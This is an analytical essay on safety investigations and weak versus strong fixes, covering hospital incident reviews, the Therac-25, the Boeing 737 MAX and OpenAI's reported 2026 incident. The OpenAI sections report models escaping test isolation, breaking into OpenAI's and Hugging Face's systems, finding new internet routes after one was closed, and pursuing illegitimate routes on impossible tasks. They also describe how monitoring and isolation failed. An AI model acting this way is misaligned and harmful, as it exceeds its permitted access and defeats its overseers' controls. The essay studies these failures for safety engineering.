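*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger and more recent sample of 300 Australian investigations, 100 each from New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland, where 77% of Australians live. All of the incidents were in the most serious category and dated from 2022 or 2023. Forty-two investigations made no recommendations. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled 4,579 recommendations from ten studies, including those from Hong Kong and New York.

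| Sample | Strong | Medium | Weak | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2016–2018 | 2% | 15% | 82% | 61% |
| Three Australian states, 2022–2023 | 6% | 51% | 43% | 16% |
| Ten pooled studies | 7% | 28% | 65% | 39% |

The last row leaves out 1,317 recommendations that did not fit the hierarchy. Of these, 656 were too vague to classify, such as "Medication incident action plan implemented". However, 280 of those 656 were the same phrase, "provide counseling", from one Brazilian hospital. Only 16 of the 4,579 recommendations were for an engineering control that forces the correct action.

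Australian hospitals seem to do much better than Hong Kong's, but the comparison depends on how researchers grade policy reviews. Both studies grade a review of an existing policy as medium strength. In Australia this was the most common recommendation, with 250 of the 1,314 classifications (some recommendations had more than one). If policy reviews were graded weak instead, the share of Australian classifications graded weak would rise from 43% to 62%.

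### Why weak fixes are so common

Investigators often lack the authority to order anything stronger. All of Hong Kong's public hospitals use the same electronic records system, so a team that finds a fault in it cannot simply ask the programmers to correct it. The proposal has to go through consultations, several committees and feasibility tests, which usually takes months, if not years. The team's report is due within eight weeks, and a department can easily arrange a training session in that time. *Suicide as an incident of severe patient harm* reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where between 65% and 85% of investigations after suicides, depending on the period, proposed only local actions, such as staff meetings, lectures and new checklists.

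Stronger fixes also cost more and need more follow-up. Kwok and colleagues add that a team may attract criticism for proposing a big change after a single incident, especially if coworkers blame the incident on one person's mistake. Investigating similar incidents together would make it easier to show that the problem lies in the system.

When investigators blame individuals, they tend to choose a weak fix. The Hong Kong teams attributed 46% of root causes to staff behaviour. The most common cause, at 30%, was that someone had not followed a policy. In many reports, the teams treated this as a deliberate violation, even when the person had forgotten a step or was unaware of the situation. Once a team has decided that forgetfulness was the cause, a reminder seems like the natural fix.

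The investigators' skills and methods also matter. The last centrally run course in root cause analysis for Hong Kong's hospitals took place in 2009, so most team members had no formal training. In Australia, investigators claimed to take a systems approach in almost all of the 300 reports, but in 32 they found causes only in the people involved. Bowditch and colleagues point out that investigators often rely entirely on interviews and documents and seldom watch the work. Investigators may therefore learn that a nurse skipped a step without learning why nurses on that ward usually skip it.

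### Changing how hospitals investigate

A seven-hospital group based in Roanoke, Virginia, tried to get stronger fixes by bringing in specialists in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their work with equipment and procedures. From September 2018, these specialists worked with investigators throughout each review. Wolf, Gorman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action*, compared 44 events from before the change with 13 from after. Four raters first graded the fixes without knowing which period they came from, then met to agree on a final grade.

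The share of events with at least one strong fix rose from 43% (19 of 44) to 69% (9 of 13), and the share with two or more rose from 7% (3 of 44) to 54% (7 of 13). The study reports a p-value of 0.123 from Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. That value matches the comparison of events with at least one strong fix, so chance could explain the first increase. The same test on events with two or more gives a p-value of about 0.0006, so chance is unlikely to explain the second.

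The specialists may not deserve all the credit. The hospitals also clarified who was responsible for what, built new software for sharing information, and involved senior leaders early so they could help with time and money. Three of the four raters were themselves human factors experts.

After one event involving a ventilator and, presumably, the magnet of an MRI scanner, the fixes ranged from weak to strong. Staff education and a report to the regulator were graded weak, and removing two-thirds of the ventilator batteries was graded intermediate. Mounting the ventilator permanently on the wall and putting magnetic-field alarms on all portable equipment were both graded strong. A wall-mounted ventilator cannot roll towards a magnet, but an alarm still needs someone to respond, and the toolkit ranks alarms among the weaker actions. Grades depend on the grader, and Wolf and colleagues themselves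 call the hierarchy "difficult to interpret".

England replaced root cause analysis across its whole health service with a method of investigation that looks at how the parts of a system interact. NHS England's *Safety action development* (2022) tells investigators to agree on "areas for improvement" before considering solutions, and then to define how they will monitor each action. Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one mental health organisation. The later reports showed more family involvement and scored higher on a quality checklist. They also contained more than twice as many recommendations, but 89% of these were administrative controls, compared with 82% before.

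One of the new recommendations was that professionals should "demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity", which is hard to test. The sample is small, and the later reports all concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the earlier ones included a medication error. Still, better analysis did not by itself produce stronger fixes. The Virginia hospitals had also provided their investigators with people who could design a change and leaders who could help pay for it.

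### Whether the industrial ranking suits hospitals

Some researchers doubt that "weak" is the right word for most of these fixes. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) examines teams at four British hospitals that looked for hazards before anyone was hurt. The teams had protected time and training in methods from other industries, so they avoided some of the pressures that follow an accident. They planned 42 safety measures. On the NIOSH hierarchy of controls, 35 were administrative controls, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution.

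Liberati and colleagues argue that such a ranking puts very different measures in the same category. "Training" covers both a lecture and a realistic group simulation. The 35 administrative controls included a trolley that kept sepsis equipment in one place and a poster naming the month's best performer. The ranking also does not account for whether a measure fits the hazard. If staff do not know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may work better than changing the equipment. It also leaves out what happens after someone chooses a measure, such as whether managers support it and respected clinicians adopt it.

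They recommend sorting measures without ranking them, and judging each one by how well it fits the hazard and whether there is a clear account of how it is supposed to work. These criteria are close to the conditions for calling a mitigation specific. An event in Virginia supports judging measures by their fit. A new employee had failed to recognise that a patient was getting worse. The investigators could not find a strong fix, despite their human factors expertise, and settled on education and better orientation and mentoring.

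The criticism is weaker as a defence of the fixes hospitals usually choose. The article does not measure whether any of the 42 measures reduced harm. The action hierarchy already ranks simulation above ordinary training, which answers part of the complaint about categories. The pooled workplace evidence also favours engineering controls over training, though much of it concerns needle injuries. A meeting about an unexplained breakdown in communication ranks low on the hierarchy and is also poorly matched to its hazard.

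Later work has mostly adjusted the ranking rather than abandoned it. Wood and Wiegmann (2020), in *Beyond the corrective action hierarchy*, proposed grading each action by how far it changes the system. *Risk Controls Identified in Action Plans Following Serious Incident Investigations* (2024) assessed the apparent strength of the measures in 126 action plans from a British hospital and also matched them to the causes that investigators had identified. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* reports that England's national course for patient safety specialists, which 483 people completed, still taught the hierarchy of controls.

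Challinor and colleagues think engineering controls suit stable hazards and standard processes better than mental health care, where risks emerge over time and patients make their own decisions. They add that physical changes to a ward can still remove some dangers. Lea and colleagues object that hospitals use these hierarchies with very little evidence from health care that the higher-ranked fixes work better.

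### Few hospitals check whether harm fell

That evidence is scarce because most of the studies grade the fixes without tracking what happened next. None of the 11 studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed gave full figures on whether similar incidents happened again. In Hong Kong, the head office checks every six months whether hospitals are carrying out the recommendations, but it does not evaluate the results. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Appendix E. Assessing the impact of actions to address incidents' root causes* covers 16 action plans from four Australian health services. The services used relevant measures to assess the effect of their actions for only two incidents.

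One American study in the review by Lea and colleagues covered intensive care at 47 hospitals, where local managers rated the effect of 277 completed actions. They rated 47% as having made things "much better", 37% as "better", 7% as having made no difference, and none as having made things worse. The managers may have been judging their own changes, and their ratings don't measure how many patients were injured.

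In Virginia, nobody reported a similar error once a strong fix was in place. However, Wolf and colleagues did not go back to check each fix, and the period after the change lasted only 17 months. If a certain kind of accident happens once every three years on average, the hospitals would have about a 62% chance of seeing none in 17 months even if they did nothing. Incident reports also miss most incidents.

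A hospital can test a specific fix without waiting for another accident. If it converts its allergy records, a pharmacist can enter an allergy for a dummy patient, prescribe the drug and see whether the software raises an alert. The attendance list from a meeting about allergies shows only that people came. An audit of how often staff check allergy histories would be more informative, but audits made up just 3% of the recommendations in Hong Kong.

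## Accident and incident investigations

Hospital reviews usually end with a recommendation, but the records of some other accidents continue long enough to show how well the first fix worked. Three of these records concern a radiation machine of the 1980s, an airliner, and an AI company's internal tests in 2026. Before each accident, somebody had relied on a safeguard that did much less than they believed, and the first repair afterward also failed.

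### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it hit a metal target with an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved equipment into the beam's path, either the target and a filter for X-rays or magnets that spread out the electrons. The most dangerous failure was for the strong beam to come on without the target in place, because the patient would then receive it almost undiluted.

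*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents in which the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Some of them died. Earlier machines had electrical and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from starting unless the equipment was in position. On the Therac-25, software checks replaced many of these interlocks, as the article's sidebar *Turntable Positioning* explains.

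In its 1983 safety analysis, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining where the figure came from. AECL left programming errors out of the analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The protection was also not independent, because the same computer set up the beam and checked it.

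The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after a few seconds and displayed an error message and "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, four times in all. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position to the computer, and redesigned the circuit so that the computer could detect the failure of any one switch. AECL then told its customers that the new design was at least 100,000 times safer, but told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

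The redesign was a specific mitigation, and a technician could check it by disconnecting a switch. But a factor of 100,000 on one path says very little about the machine. If a share *s* of the overdose risk came from faulty switches, the risk after the repair, as a fraction of the old risk, was

(1 − *s*) + *s* / 100,000

If the switches accounted for half of the risk, the repair made the machine twice as safe. If they accounted for nine-tenths, it made the machine about ten times as safe, and if they accounted for none, it made the machine no safer. AECL had calculated the repair's effect on the switches but had no good evidence about their share of the risk, *s*.

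The new circuit was in place for the rest of the accidents (Hackaday, 2015). A patient in Yakima, Washington, was overdosed in December 1985, and two more were overdosed in Tyler, Texas, the following spring. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine and again failed to reproduce the fault. One of them told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the clinic put it back into service on 7 April 1986. The second Tyler patient received a fatal dose four days later.

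Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, worked out the cause with the operator. She had typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. If an operator made the correction within about eight seconds, part of the software missed it, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. Even perfect switches would not have detected the fault, because they would have correctly shown the turntable in the electron position.

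AECL's next measure targeted the correct failure path. In a letter, it told clinics to remove the cap of the key that moved the cursor back up the screen and to cover the contacts with tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. In January 1987 another Yakima patient received a fatal overdose because of a different software fault that did not involve that key. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and on that pass the software skipped its check of the turntable.

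Two specific fixes had each addressed one actual or suspected path to the accident and left others open. All of these paths could hurt a patient only if a strong beam came on without the right equipment in front of it. A barrier at that last step can protect patients regardless of which fault came first. *The Therac-25 Incidents* describes what amounts to a natural experiment. The older Therac-20 contained the software error behind the Tyler deaths, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. At a clinic in Chicago, the error blew fuses when students typed in unusual ways, and for a long time nobody knew why.

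In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor on the turntable, and in November Canadian regulators asked AECL for more hardware interlocks. AECL did not add the sensor until after the 1987 accident, when it also added a circuit that could shut off the beam without the software.

The accident path no longer had a hardware barrier, and the clinics could not have relied on their operators to notice a failure either. Some operators saw as many as 40 harmless malfunctions of one kind in a day, and the manual did not explain the error codes. During the first Tyler accident, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could neither see nor hear the patient.

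Engineers have not fully learned the lesson about independent hardware. Where they still use hardware backups, software often controls them, as Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The manufacturer of the Therac-25 relied on software to replace hardware safeguards, while Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to compensate for software failures. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. At steep nose-up angles, they tend to make the nose rise more easily than the certification rules allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

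MCAS read the angle from one sensor at a time, although the plane has two. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep climb, MCAS pushed the nose down, and if the pilots corrected it, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed again. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake. It expected pilots to recognise the problem as a runaway tail, counter it with the controls, and switch off the electric motor that moves the tail, all of which they had learned to do on older 737s. On that basis it rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure. American guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure may occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single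 fault may cause it. The assumption about pilots therefore made a difference of up to 10,000 times in the failure rate Boeing had to meet, and it made reliance on a single sensor acceptable. Operators of chemical plants usually earn a factor of ten. (The comparison is rough, because pilots train in simulators and fly in pairs.)

In its September 2019 safety recommendations, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly if the tail moved without warning. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. On a real flight, that sensor also set off several other alerts. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.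 Each alert had its own checklist. The Board recommended that wherever a manufacturer assumes an immediate and correct response from pilots, it should assess the effect of every alert they would face at that moment.

According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, Boeing expected pilots to react within about four seconds. But in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

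Boeing's case has some support from the evening before the Lion Air crash, when another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabilizer trim motor and flew on to Jakarta by hand. The next day's captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, according to Indonesia's final accident report, before he handed over to his first officer and the crew lost control. One success in two flights is alarming for a barrier that needs to work nearly every time. The flight manuals did not mention MCAS.

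After the crash of Lion Air flight 610, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first issued a bulletin reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA analysis, later published by the House committee, estimated that without the new software the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 in 100 crews responded correctly. The bulletin was specific and addressed the right failure, but it relied on pilots to respond to that failure instead of preventing it. The new software was still not on the aircraft when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off and crashed four months later.

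The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. So even pilots who switched off the motor, as the bulletin instructed, might not be able to recover unless they did so early and kept their speed down.

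Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned the system. The table sorts the main changes the FAA required.

| Change | Type | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Engineering control | Blocks the path from a single bad sensor |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep | Engineering control | Ends the repeated pushes |
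| MCAS cannot move the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column | Engineering control | Leaves the crew able to hold the nose up |
| The two flight computers check each other's commands to the tail | Engineering control | Blocks some faults in the computers themselves |
| Boeing separates certain wires to the tail motor | Engineering control | Makes a dangerous short circuit less likely |
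| An alert tells pilots when the sensors disagree | Warning | Helps the crew to notice the fault |
| Crews get new checklists and simulator training | Administrative control | Helps the crew to respond |

The alert in the second-to-last rows was supposed to exist already, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing had known about the mistake since 2017.

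The first three changes provide most of the protection, and each still limits the danger if another fails. If the sensor comparison fails, for example, MCAS can still push the nose down only once and by a limited amount. These changes are also easier to check than a pilot's reaction, since a test engineer can feed the computer two conflicting angle-of-attack readings and see whether MCAS shuts off. The FAA found that pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so shutting it off is a safe response.

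The path is still only blocked, not removed, because two sensors can fail in the same way at once, and the computer then detects no disagreement. Something similar happened on a Lufthansa Airbus over Spain in November 2014, when two of its three sensors froze at the same angle and the computers rejected the third, which was right. The plane lost about 4,000 feet before the crew, with advice from engineers on the ground, found a way to stop the computers acting on the false readings.

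Boeing could have removed the path by removing MCAS. The New York Times reported that Jim Marko, an official at Transport Canada, proposed this to other regulators in a November 2019 email. But without MCAS, the plane would have had the handling problem that Boeing designed it to fix. The redesign also did nothing about unrelated dangers. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts.

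### OpenAI's tests and its offline training

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

A capable model reached someone else's computers through a connection it should not have had. OpenAI had relied on isolation to prevent this, and staff had tested the isolation beforehand, but there was very little else to stop the model if it failed. OpenAI already monitored much of its training and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it did not run that monitoring on these tests. It had also left out several safeguards that its customers' models have, because it wanted to learn what the models could do without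 them.

An internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the staff who handled a security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. They closed one known route and took some further precautions, and the tests resumed. Within days the models had found other routes. This looks a lot like the Hamilton switch, except that OpenAI's staff had closed a route that really existed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led the company to discover its part in it.

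OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In this stage of training, models attempt tasks and get scores for the results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. The company had a second reason to slow down because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

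A pause removes a path completely, because a model that is not running cannot reach anything, but it is meant to be temporary. Once work resumes, safety depends on the state of the path, which OpenAI changed in two ways in August. It strengthened the isolation, aiming to ensure that no single breach would be enough to reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

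A real incident tested the new arrangement within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later safety document, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes after that. The job stopped about two and a half hours later.

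The monitoring quickly caught a breach of the strengthened isolation, which nobody had managed in July. But a model can do a great deal in two and a half hours, and nearly all of that delay came after a person had started looking. If this was an alert of the most severe class, the delay also far exceeded the 30 minutes that applied to that class. OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models, until 1 October.

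After this second breach, OpenAI stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), a news agency report, reports that OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), monitoring and internet infrastructure security. Models that need to practise searching now use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the current arrangement.

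### Watching a connection or taking it away

When a model has a permitted connection to the outside, someone or something has to judge each use of it. Harmful uses are rare, and missing one may be enough to cause an incident. Experiments on attention suggest that people are bad at spotting rare events like these, and automatic monitors also fail sometimes. If no connection is permitted, any contact with the outside is a fault, so the system can stop the job automatically, which OpenAI says it now does. In September, people deliberated for hours over such an event, and they should no longer need to.

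OpenAI also built a central control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It is a better barrier than that number suggests because it doesn't depend on each researcher writing a stop function into their program, and because the models' output also stops if the control itself breaks down, just as a mixing valve shuts off the hot water when the cold supply fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect a problem or decide to give the order. Those steps took up most of the delay in September, so the automatic stop is the more important of the two changes.

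Monitoring and isolation also have different drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, for as long as that work runs, though the figure varies widely between jobs. Isolation requires more up front. OpenAI had to move or rebuild its research systems one at a time, and it describes the cost and the delays to research as "great" without giving a figure for either. Isolation may also have a lasting drawback, since a stored copy of the web goes out of date and does not respond as a live site does.

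OpenAI uses both isolation and monitoring, with good reason. Taking the computers offline has not strictly removed the path to the internet, because they are still in a building with networks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack the new isolation, they found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Finding such gaps in a deliberate test is far better than finding them as the company did in July, but it shows that the path is blocked by a barrier whose failure rate nobody yet knows. The company learned through monitoring that the August barrier had failed, and it will presumably learn of the next failure the same way.

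The internet connection also returns before release, when OpenAI's employees use new models for ordinary work. According to 日本時事新聞, the models can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. To manage it, the company relies mainly on the model's training, automatic filters and monitoring, so access is mostly watched rather than blocked. Removing the connection during training protects the world from models when they are least tested, but it doesn't show how a model that has practised on a stored copy of the web will behave on the live one.

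OpenAI has also chosen to train its models to stop, or ask for help, when a task appears broken or impossible, which acts earlier on the path to the incident. It found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident came from this group. Models that could not find a legitimate answer kept looking for another way. Removing impossible tasks would take away some of the pressure to do so, but a test of a new model needs some tasks that older ones failed. The training could help on paths that nobody has listed, where isolation may not, but it will be harder to show that it works.

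One of OpenAI's results raises a similar question. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding systems during such tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. That is a large effect for a measure that consists mostly of instructions on how to behave. But the test covers only the kind of misbehaviour that the company had just studied in detail, and the formula for the Therac-25's switches applies here as well.

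### What case reports leave out

A single accident can refute a claim that something is impossible. After the accidents in Tyler, nobody could reasonably claim that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. But an accident report cannot show how often a type of safeguard fails, because investigations begin only when something has gone wrong. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. Interlocks that stopped a beam and first repairs that permanently solved a problem rarely become famous cases, so the failure of the first repair in all three cases here does not show how often first repairs fail in general.

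Investigators also know the outcome, which can affect how they judge the actions that preceded it. In a 1991 experiment in JAMA, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one.

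The same difficulty affects judgements about missed warnings. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but by then the company knew which behaviour mattered and had used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at finding that behaviour in old records. The September breach is better evidence, because nobody knew it was coming when the monitoring had to catch it. Likewise, the test pilot's ten seconds in the simulator in 2012 stand out now, but nobody has had a reason to look up the thousands of other simulator results.

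How much an investigation reveals depends largely on who conducts it. According to *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later account of the Therac-25, there was never an official investigation, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and tested the software. Aviation has independent investigators with legal powers, but they can still disagree. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 traced the false sensor reading to an electrical fault in the aircraft, while the American and French investigators thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. Comparing two sensors guards against either cause. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own incident, although two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately. A company may not report every incident. In September, Fortune (2026) described evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents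 had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication.

Cases in which an alert person prevented an accident are the most likely to go unrecorded, so the record understates the value of general vigilance. Some industries try to collect these cases. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes and near misses, usually without a penalty from the FAA. NASA warns that the reports cannot be used to measure how often events happen, because people choose what to report.

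The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft safely to Jakarta recorded the faulty airspeed and altitude readings in the log. They did not mention that the control column had been shaking or that they had had to switch off the tail motor, so the mechanics who worked on the plane that night did not know how serious the fault was. Investigators learned these details from the flight recorder, which they examined because the aircraft crashed the next morning.

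## Tests of AI safeguards before release

A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to find weak safeguards before an accident exposes them. It has many measures to choose from. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents, including government guidance, a Californian bill and academic reports. The database, an MIT project, divides them into four groups.

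| Group | Measures | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), monitoring after release (50) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), board structure (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Safety engineering (38), security of models and infrastructure (32) |

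The other 16 fitted none of the groups. Some described a general condition, such as "safety culture", and one was "avoiding hype".

Only about one measure in eight is classified as technical, and that category does not correspond exactly to engineering controls. Removing harmful material from training data counts as data governance, while training a model to follow human values counts as technical. The numbers also depend on how finely each document divides its advice, and one American government document supplied 203 of the 831 measures. Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether any of the measures work.

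Four of the documents, with 71 measures between them, also never link measures to risks. Seven others, with 539 measures, do so explicitly, but a risk is much broader than a failure path. One framework pairs the measure "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk that an AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones. A company could build almost anything and call it such a system. To write a measure that can fail a test, the company would first need a description of how the harm could happen.

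### Can engineers list AI failure paths in advance?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought in 2021 that AI developers could make their systems safe by adopting the practices of other engineering professions. He said that people worried about human extinction had rejected those practices wholesale, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes smart people had ever made. A year later he asked for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

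Achiam had also helped to try the approach on Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). A hazard analysis normally starts from the known ways parts fail. Nobody knew these for a language model, so the team first measured what Codex could and could not do. They then listed hazards, rated each for severity (1 to 4) and likelihood (A to E), chose controls, estimated the new rating with those controls in place, and wrote down how they would verify each control.

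In one entry, a programmer gives Codex code that contains a bug, and Codex continues it with more bugs. The team rated this risk 2B, which is unacceptable under their scheme. They meant to lower it to 2C, a level at which senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk, through security scanning tools, extra training and better documentation. The letters, which indicate probability, were estimates because the team had little data. To verify the controls, the team proposed human evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

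The list has held up unevenly. It included programmers who trust the model too much and miss mistakes they would otherwise have caught, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". Experiments in 2026 found people doing this. The team also rated it improbable that Codex would help someone build a weapons system, because it could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Coding agents can now do far more, so the rating no longer holds for them. The published hazards also do not include a model breaking out of its tests and into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. That omission was reasonable in 2022, because Codex could not act on its own. A list of failure paths written for one AI model may miss some that apply to the next model.

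Newer work uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson helped develop. The analyst diagrams who or what controls each part of a system, then asks how each control action could lead to harm, for instance if nobody takes it or it comes too late. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI system and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss.

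In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, written for a workshop in the summer of 2026, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed a coding agent used inside an imaginary AI company. They rejected numerical risk models because there is no agreed way to break a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate, and no mature test of what models are inclined to do. They could still describe hazards without such models, including that monitoring and intervention might be too slow to stop the agent. OpenAI's slow halt of a training job that September was an example of this hazard.

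So engineers can name some AI failure paths before anything goes wrong, but they can't show that they have named them all. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would probably produce a different list. It is also unclear how hard companies have tried to find these paths. Mylius wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies did not describe in detail any structured method of finding hazards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

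### The reply that the field is too immature

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, answers Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Colleagues at his old engineering firm built a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew what the sensor had to measure and the heat and radiation it would face, and they understood it well enough to predict its test results quantitatively. An unexpected result could therefore reveal something they had overlooked.

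Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994, nobody could have given Bezos a specification for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Such an AI would be valuable because it would do things nobody could specify in advance. Byrnes argues that listing only what it must *not* do doesn't help much, because a capable AI that follows the letter of the list will find loopholes. If developers knew how to make it follow the spirit of the list, they could just tell it not to do bad things, but they don't know how to do that.

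*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about monitoring. OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said the hull would fail, the company pointed to the sensors that monitored the hull's condition. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate knew that this was an emergency. The submersible made several more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023 and killed everyone aboard.

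The people monitoring this path to failure had no reading at which they would stop, and AI monitoring could have the same flaw. However, the case also supports Achiam, because OceanGate's own director of marine operations had identified both the path and a test for it in 2018. The company fired him after he said that repeated dives could damage the hull, that it could fail in milliseconds, and that someone should scan it for flaws before it carried people.

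Byrnes considers engineering standards the bare minimum for any system that has to work the first time, and he criticises companies for racing to build an AI that nobody can specify. He and Achiam therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone can write the specification soon. Byrnes seems to be right that nobody can soon write one for an AI with an open-ended job. But a team can already specify a narrower requirement, such as "no model in training can reach the internet", and attack its own system to test whether it meets the requirement.

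### Judging a model and judging a system in use

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that AI developers usually judge a model "upstream", by what it can do in general, such as help someone make a weapon, while safety engineers judge a system "downstream", in the place where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A general test of the robot's abilities would not show which of these safeguards it needs.

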